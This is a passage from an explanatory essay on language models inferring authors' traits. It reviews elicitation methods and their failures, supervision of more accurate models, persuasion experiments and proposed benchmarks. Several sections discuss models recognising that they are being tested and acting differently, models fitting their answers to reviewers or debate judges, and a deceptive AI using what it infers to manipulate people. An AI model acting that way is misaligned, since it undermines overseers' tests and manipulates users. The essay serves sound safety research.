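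Even if a probe clearly found more in a model's activations than the model's answers show, that would not by itself show that the model is further ahead of people. Human readers may also notice things they can't put into words, and nobody can attach a probe to them. A fair comparison could score the model and probe together against people on new authors. Because the probe would have learned from labelled examples, the people should also get some practice with correct answers.

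### Measuring truesight without a list of traits

Probes can find only what researchers think to look for and have labels for. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, Gwern Branwen proposes a way to estimate the total amount a model has inferred about an author. He argues that questioning a model can reveal knowledge but cannot show its absence, because the model may be unable to put the knowledge into words, may have a reason to deceive, or may not have been asked the right question.

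Branwen proposes using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number stands for one recognisable feature, such as "mentions San Francisco". He compares the list to DNA. Researchers can learn a lot by comparing twins' DNA without knowing what each gene does, and they could likewise compare these lists for texts by the same author and by different authors.

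In Branwen's proposal, researchers would first collect an author's writing on many topics and keep the features that stay the same, which he calls a persona. They would then make the model predict one author's text as if a different author had written it, and measure how much worse its predictions become. Suppose the wrong persona adds 0.01 bits per character to the model's prediction error, a figure Branwen uses for illustration. Over 1,000 characters, that adds up to 10 bits, so the model gives the text a probability about 1,000 times lower than with the right persona.

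Next, they would tell the model the author's true age, sex and location and see how much of the loss disappears. The rest would come from other things the model had inferred. They could also ask the persona where it is from, on the theory that the most likely reply would be the model's best guess about the author.

This proposal has no results yet, and it has some likely difficulties. Forcing a persona on a model might damage its predictions for reasons unrelated to the author. People also return to the same subjects, so features that stay the same across an author's texts could reflect an interest in football or gardening more than character. The method would measure how much the model's inferences help it predict words, but researchers would still need recorded facts to check whether those inferences are true.

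### Why gender makes a convenient test

Wen and colleagues wanted to elicit abilities on tasks for which people cannot provide reliable labels. Such tasks are hard to study because researchers can't score a method without knowing the right answers. People judge the blog pairs poorly, but the bloggers stated their own gender, so researchers can hide the true answers during elicitation and use them only for scoring. The researchers explain in a footnote that they wanted to know how much of the ability a model already had, not to make models better at guessing gender.

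### Internal Coherence Maximization

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, needs a base model, a description of the task and a set of examples without labels. It searches for labels that predict one another and do not contradict each other. It scores a set of labelled examples *D* as

$$U(D)=\alpha P(D)-I(D)$$

*P(D)* measures mutual predictability. The program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It then adds up the results:

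$$P(D)=\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a pair of posts and $y_i$ is its label. The total is zero or below, and it is closer to zero when each label is easy to guess from the rest. *I(D)* counts contradictions, and *α* sets how much predictability matters compared with contradictions. Wen and colleagues started with an *α* of 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was too slow.

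Suppose there are four pairs of posts, each with one post by a man and one by a woman. Pair 1 has a post about repairing a computer, then one about a wedding, and pair 2 has the same posts in the opposite order. Pair 3 has a post about football, then one about choir practice, and pair 4 reverses them. For each pair, the model labels the claim "a man wrote the first post and a woman the second" as true or false. The claim must be true for exactly one of pairs 1 and 2, and for exactly one of pairs 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented.

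| Labels for pairs 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | *P(D)* | *I(D)* | *U(D)* with *α* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

In the top row, the texts about the computer and the football are labeled as written by men. A single idea fits all of these labels, so the model can predict each one from the others. The labels in the second row are reversed, but they follow an equally clear pattern. The model assigns them a lower probability only because the claim mentions a man and the model has learned something about what men write. The labels in the third row follow no clear pattern, so each is hard to predict from the others.

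Calling every claim true gets the best score, although it makes no sense. The labels are very easy to predict, and the contradictions cost only four points (there are two, but the formula counts each from both sides). Wen and colleagues found that maximising *U* alone did leave many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

1. Give random labels to about eight examples and repair any contradictions.
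2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent choice for the two examples and keep the one with the highest *U*.
4. Accept the change if *U* has risen. If *U* has fallen by an amount *d*, accept the change anyway with probability $e^{-d/T}$.
5. Lower *T* and return to step 2.

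Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. A change that lowers *U* by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted when *T* is 10, but less than a 1% chance when *T* is 1. After the search, the labelled examples go into a prompt, and the model judges new pairs.

The method never checks whether a label is true. If a woman wrote the football post, the top row of the table would still rank above every other consistent set of labels.

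### Human labels and chat models

The Llama base model reached about 80% on the blog pairs with labels from this search, as it did with golden labels. With labels from the chat model GPT-4o, it reached 77%. Wen and colleagues report that neither prompting with their annotators' labels nor using commercial chat models instead brought out all that the base model could do.

The five annotators' labels were barely better than random, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that giving the model randomly labelled examples made it significantly less accurate on this task than giving it none. The failure of the human labels therefore shows mainly that these labels contained little useful information. Better readers, such as the Twitter workers voting in groups, might have provided useful labels.

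The kind of mistake in the labels matters as well as the number. In other tasks, Wen and colleagues compared their search's labels with equally accurate labels that had random errors. The search's labels always worked better, perhaps because they fitted the model's understanding of the task.

The hidden ability on the blog pairs may also be smaller than it first appeared. Golden labels added about 15 points to the base model's zero-shot score in the original results, but only about three in the re-run by Shrivastava and colleagues. In the re-run, zero-shot prompting alone brought out most of the ability that had seemed hidden.

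### Trouble reproducing the search

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran the official code for the search itself. On the blog pairs, the accuracy of its labels reached about 65% and then gradually fell to about 60%. On another task, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot replies, accuracy reached about 75% and then collapsed to 46%. They confirmed with the original researchers that their settings matched, and others told them of similar problems.

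Stopping at the peak would not be a fair solution, because anyone using the method in practice would have no true labels to identify the peak. At 60%, the labels were worse than the answers the model gave without examples in the same researchers' tests.

A much simpler technique, bootstrapping, did as well as golden labels on the blog pairs. The model first answers without examples, then its answers become the labels in the prompt for the next round, and the process repeats. The versions that matched golden labels either kept only the most confident answers or corrected contradictory ones between rounds. Bootstrapping also takes much less computation. The original search rechecks every existing label each time it considers a new one, so labelling *n* examples takes at least about *n*²/2 runs of the model, or roughly 33,000 for 256 examples. The search took hours on four high-end processors,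 while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such different methods can give similar results because they all search, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers to which the model assigns the highest joint probability. This works when the model's starting assumptions are close to the truth, but it does not guard against error when they are not.

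Wen and colleagues showed one such failure themselves. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model to pick the better poem. Their method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun had nothing to do with how the model judged poems.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) later used the method to predict how people in different countries answer opinion questions. Adding four human labels for Nigeria, one of the countries where the method had done worst, raised accuracy from about 50% by more than thirty points. The method's labels became less coherent as they became more accurate, so the most coherent set had not been the right one. A few correct labels can therefore help a lot, even when many poor ones do not.

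### Three realistic conditions

Some of the same researchers then tested a wider range of methods under harder conditions. They published a paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), and in March 2026 a shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They also tried methods that learn from easy questions with known answers and then move to harder ones. No technique was reliable under all three of these conditions:

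- **Another feature stands out more than the truth.** The researchers asked models to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On mathematics problems, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the solutions.
- **One answer is much more common in the training examples.** The researchers asked models to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing examples that were all or almost all safe. They measured how often a method would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. Only one method did better than 75%. It had learned from an easy task instead of these examples, and it reached 87% with a large model but only 67% with a small one.
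- **Some questions have no answer that the model could know.** The researchers mixed mathematics with statements of political values. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the values, but the methods were about equally confident about both. Bootstrapping ended up marking the politically liberal statements as correct.

Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping in place of Internal Coherence Maximization and did not use the blog pairs, so their results are only indirect evidence about author profiling.

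The blog pairs largely avoid these difficulties. Each pair has one male and one female author and a recorded answer, and common stereotypes about what men and women write are right more often than not. Many real uses would be harder. For example, a website might want to use messages to find the few children among its adult users. Almost all its examples would come from adults, slang might stand out more than age, and some messages would be too short for anyone to judge. Without recorded ages, the site could produce a list of adults who use slang and never discover the mistake.

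## What a superhuman reader would change in safety assessment

### The reassuring inference

AI companies decide whether a new model is safe to release partly by having people examine its answers and behaviour. The ceiling argument seems to justify trusting these checks:

1. Language models learn from text that people wrote.
2. A system that learns from people's text can at most match people's ability.
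3. So for any task, somebody can do it at least as well as the model.
4. That person can check the model's work and notice when it is wrong or dishonest.

The claim that such a system can at most match people covers every task. If *M(T)* is the model's accuracy on task *T* and *H(T)* is the best person's, it amounts to

$$M(T)\le H(T)\quad\text{for every task } T$$

One task on which a model trained only to imitate text beats the best person is enough to refute this claim. Beating the average person but not the best refutes only a weaker claim, in which *H(T)* is the average person's accuracy. The blog-pair test of Wen and colleagues refutes the weaker claim but perhaps not the stronger one.

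A counterexample in reading people doesn't show how well models do at other tasks. Guessing facts about authors may be a special case, because so many writers state those facts in their text. Planning a long project means reacting to events that no text describes in advance, and science depends on experiments that nobody has done yet. A model could therefore read people better than anyone and still be a poor planner, scientist or liar. Someone may still have other reasons to think that models plan badly, but can no longer infer it from the fact that models learned from people.

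Whether or not the ceiling exists, being able to match a model is also an unreliable guide to being able to check its work. People can sometimes supervise a system that outperforms them, because checking can be much easier than doing. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two primes multiply to give a certain number, however hard the primes were to find. But people who could match a model may not have time to check its work. GPT-4 profiled Reddit users about 240 times as fast as the researchers who labelled them.

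Guesses about an author are much harder to check than the factors of a number. If someone guesses that a man wrote a post, a checker who has no record of the author's sex can only read the post and guess too.

### The objection that this is a narrow skill

A sceptic can reply that guessing gender from word counts is a narrow statistical skill, which software such as the program by Argamon and colleagues had long before chatbots existed. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, list studies in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from Facebook likes, tweets and pictures people liked on Flickr. The sceptic can add that pocket calculators also outperform people at a narrow task, and that this doesn't make them a supervision concern.

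If a language model and a word-counting program both identify gender correctly 80% of the time, their accuracy gives no reason to think the language model is more dangerous. But the word-counting program only produces a label, and a person has to decide what to do with it. In a chat model, the same network makes the inference and writes the reply. When Chen and colleagues changed Llama's representation of a user's socioeconomic status, the model's advice about flights changed too.

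This difference explains how the skill could matter for safety. Showing that it does matter would require evidence that people can't supervise such a model, that the model recognises when they are testing it, or that it uses what it infers to manipulate them.

### Supervising a more accurate judge

Suppose a model judges 80% of authors correctly, a human reviewer judges 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 56% of the authors, and those shared answers will be right 86% of the time. When they disagree, the model will be right 73% of the time. A reviewer who overrules the model at every disagreement will reduce accuracy from 80% to 60%.

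The reviewer cannot correct the model from the text alone, but disagreements between the two are still a sensible place to look for more evidence. The model is wrong in 27% of the cases where they disagree, compared with 14% of the cases where they agree.

Training the model on this reviewer's ratings would be worse than asking for a second opinion. A model that always gave the true answer would satisfy the reviewer 60% of the time, while one that always predicted the reviewer's own guess would do so every time. The ratings would therefore reward the model for reading the reviewer instead of the author. Methods such as Internal Coherence Maximization avoid human labels for this reason, though they can fail in other ways.

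Researchers can check a model's guess about an author's sex or age by asking the author. Many more important judgments can't be checked this way when the decision has to be made, such as whether a user who asks about medicines is in danger. If a model disagreed with its supervisors about this user, they could not tell from the conversation whether it had detected something they had missed or made a mistake. They would have to rely on its record in earlier cases where the right answer was later established.

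One proposal for supervising more capable models is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. The judge may recognise a flaw once the opposing model points it out, even if they couldn't have found it alone. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested this idea on subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own prior beliefs, which were measured beforehand. The researchers take this as preliminary support for the view that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

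Subjective questions have no answer key, however, so this test can't show whether debate brings judges closer to the truth. Debate also rewards a model for fitting its arguments to the judge. A model that could tell from a judge's comments which arguments would impress that judge might win even when it was wrong.

### Recognising a test

A model may also read the people who test it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Truesight* argues that the more advanced forms of this awareness require a model to infer who is asking, in what context and why. The style of even a carefully worded question may reveal more about its writer than the writer intended. Companies use test results to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, and the prediction fails if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

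*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models can tell whether a record comes from a test. The models read 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Some were chats, and others were longer tasks, mostly coding, in which an AI system had acted on its own. For each record, a model answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and the record's score was the share of answers pointing to a test.

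The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The twelve models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, and each company's newest model did better than its predecessors. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 0.89 corresponds to classifying about 81% of records correctly.

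Li and colleagues compared the models with one another and not with people, so these scores do not show superhuman ability. A model could also get part of its score without inferring anything about who wrote the prompts. Chats made up 76% of the test records but only 56% of the real ones, so calling every chat a test and everything else real would give an AUROC of 0.60. Several of the tests are also public, so the models may have seen the questions in training.

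Style influenced the models' scores but did not make them more accurate. In a separate experiment, the models scored records that differed in which AI had written the replies. All the records came from real use, so the right answer was always the same. Yet every model rated the replies by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which AI had written the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, mostly because of differences in style.

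Researchers have also looked for this recognition inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. According to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), larger models are better at detecting tests. Garg's objection to the dashboard probes applies here too, since a probe may detect only differences in wording between the two sets of prompts.

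Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it, and Li and colleagues cite several of these cards. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested more often as training went on, with the rate rising from 20% to 80%. Several works, including Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7, show that changing the activations linked to awareness of being tested also changes behaviour relevant to safety. This is the most worrying part of the evidence, because it means that awareness can alter a test's result.

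How well a model identifies tests when asked is roughly an upper limit on how well it would notice them unasked. Tests are also rare in ordinary use. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, a model that classified 81% of each kind correctly would mistake about 190 of the 999 real conversations for tests. Li and colleagues want developers to report how recognisable each test is alongside its results, so readers can judge how much to trust those results.

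### Persuasion

*Language Models Model Us* compares a deceptive AI system with a con artist. A single unbelievable claim can permanently end a victim's trust, so sustaining a long deception requires a good idea of what the victim will believe. If so, a model that reads people better than people do might also be better at manipulating them.

Models can already out-persuade people in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The table compares their change in agreement to the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

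| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13–14 |

This is a much stronger human baseline than in any of the author-profiling tests. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals, could prepare for weeks, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the main analysis, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

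The models' advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims closely predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

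If the models had won by reading people better, they should have kept some of their lead at human speed. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between people and models could have been due to chance. The models might have read people better and lost that advantage through some other weakness, but nothing in the results suggests this.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, the models' effect on opinions had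 also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Whether knowing the reader helps

Other experiments test more directly whether a model persuades people better when it knows something about them, and they mostly find that this knowledge helps very little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared models with and without information about participants. Some models received each participant's opinion and the reasons for it, while others also learned from details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the change in agreement on average, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

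Earlier work also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's tailored and untailored political messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

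Salvi and colleagues originally reported a larger benefit. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some opponents the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of increasing agreement than a human opponent without it. That figure combines the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person with the effect of the personal information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the second effect, and the original paper reported this difference as statistically significant.

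Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* in September 2026 to fix a calculation error. They now estimate that the information raised GPT-4's odds by 49% (95% confidence interval: −3% to +128%). The experiment was too small to show whether the information helped a great deal or not at all. People given the same information did no better than people without it.

Some evidence points the other way. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT's messages influenced attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health when they matched readers' psychological traits, including the Big Five. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) warns that combining such messages with personality inference could produce a "manipulation machine" that exploits people's individual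 weaknesses without human effort.

Misjudging the reader can also do harm. In two experiments for *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), people read charity appeals and divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some appeals matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were written for a person with the opposite traits, and some were generic. Matched appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of the experiments, with 13.7% of the bonus compared with 11.1%.

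Whether a persuader gains by tailoring a message depends on how often it judges the reader correctly. If a correct match gains *g* over a generic message, a mismatch loses *c*, and the persuader is right with probability *p*, the expected gain is

$$pg-(1-p)c$$

In the same experiment, readers rated the model's matched and generic appeals almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, and its mismatched appeals less so, at 4.55. For these ratings, the gain from matching (*g*) is about zero and the loss from mismatching (*c*) is about 0.4, so tailoring adds risk without benefit. For donations, *g* was 2.6 percentage points and *c* was 0.1, so even a persuader who read people inaccurately would gain by tailoring. These values of *c* apply to a persuader who gets all four traits wrong, which would seldom happen.

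Most of these experiments gave the model facts that participants reported about themselves. If knowing someone's actual age and politics adds so little, guessing them more accurately than a person would cannot add much either. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that better demographic inference would make models much more manipulative.

Comparing a model that has a profile of the other person with one that doesn't is weaker evidence about other kinds of inference. In a conversation, the model without a profile still reads the person's replies, so the comparison doesn't measure everything a model gains from reading people. A con artist would also care less about a victim's age than about what the victim fears and whom they trust. *Language Models Model Us* makes a similar point and treats demographic traits only as a convenient place to start.

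A small experiment suggests that a person's reactions during a conversation might be more useful for persuading them than a profile. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people discuss their opinions with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset. In some conversations, the model secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before learning this, participants rated the model 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data.

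Only the model with the data was instructed to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone, so the instructions may explain some of the difference. The study also didn't test inference from text, although hesitation, irritation or sudden enthusiasm in someone's messages might provide similar information.

A better experiment would test the model's own inferences. Researchers could give the model no profile, a true profile, a profile it had inferred from the participant's earlier writing, or one a human reader had inferred from the same writing. If the model persuaded participants more with its own profile than with the human reader's, its greater accuracy would have had a practical effect.

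### Company thresholds for manipulation

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that describe which abilities would require stronger protections before release, but they have treated persuasion differently. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle it through its rules for models and users. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that somebody could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

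A threshold based on effects has the advantage of covering both a model that overwhelms people with claims and one that exploits what it knows about them. The experiments suggest that the first method is currently more effective. But a model could become much better at inferring facts about users without coming any closer to this threshold, so the threshold would not alert assessors that a model could identify anonymous authors or had become too accurate for its human raters to correct.

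### Measuring the ability

*Truesight* proposes a test called TruesightBench that would directly measure how well models infer facts about authors from their writing. The test has produced no results, but its design addresses many of the problems with earlier tests. Researchers would recruit people to write several short texts each, on set topics and in different genres, and would record facts such as their native language, region, education and profession. Since these texts would be unpublished, a model could not have memorised them. A separate set of public authors would show how much models gain from having seen someone's writing before.

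The model would choose from a fixed list of answers. Where possible, the researchers would use the probability it assigns to each answer, to avoid refusals and vague replies. In a second task, the model would pick a text's author from candidate lists of different lengths.

Each text would also appear in three altered versions: one with the names of people, places and organisations hidden, one with standardised capitals and punctuation, and one paraphrased. The proposal counts accuracy that remains after these changes as evidence of real skill at inference. This makes sense for hidden names, but a paraphrase removes much of the author's own wording, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The results would be easier to interpret if they showed how much accuracy drops with each change. Suppose a model scores 80% on a two-way question with the original texts, 77% with names hidden, and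 62% when the texts are also paraphrased. Names then account for about three points and wording for about fifteen, while the remaining twelve points above chance come mostly from what the authors chose to say.

As a baseline, the test would include an older kind of program that uses the frequency of common words, punctuation and sentence length. This comparison would settle part of the dispute with the sceptic. If the program matched the language model on the same texts, the model would have shown no new ability to read authors, even if it did much better than people.

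To find out whether people could supervise a model, researchers would need to know how well experienced readers, such as teachers and editors, do the same task when they have enough time. *Truesight* suggests giving people in the human baseline time limits similar to a model's, but a model may answer in seconds, and a person who has to do the same will mostly be guessing.

The test would also have to be much larger than the 100 blog pairs that Wen and colleagues gave their annotators. If a model's true accuracy is 80% and the best person's is 75%, the number of texts each must judge for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

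$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times0.20+0.75\times0.25)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}090$$

Fewer texts would be enough if the model and the person read the same ones and tended to make the same mistakes. Few people would be willing to judge a thousand texts, so researchers might first run a shorter round to find the best readers and then test those few at length.

Demographic facts are the easiest to record but may not be the most relevant to safety. *Language Models Model Us* suggests measuring how well a model understands a user by how well it predicts the user's next words. This would cover beliefs and habits that no questionnaire asks about, but the model would also score well on people who repeat themselves. Testing it again with another author's earlier messages in place of the user's, much as Branwen proposes, would help correct for this.

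The same recruited authors could help measure evaluation awareness. Each could write some requests for help they actually needed and others meant to test an AI system, on the same topics and of similar length. Models and people would then try to tell which requests were tests. A model could not succeed by recognising a public test or by noticing that one set contained more coding tasks. Comparing its score with people's would show whether it was better than human readers at recognising why someone had written a request.
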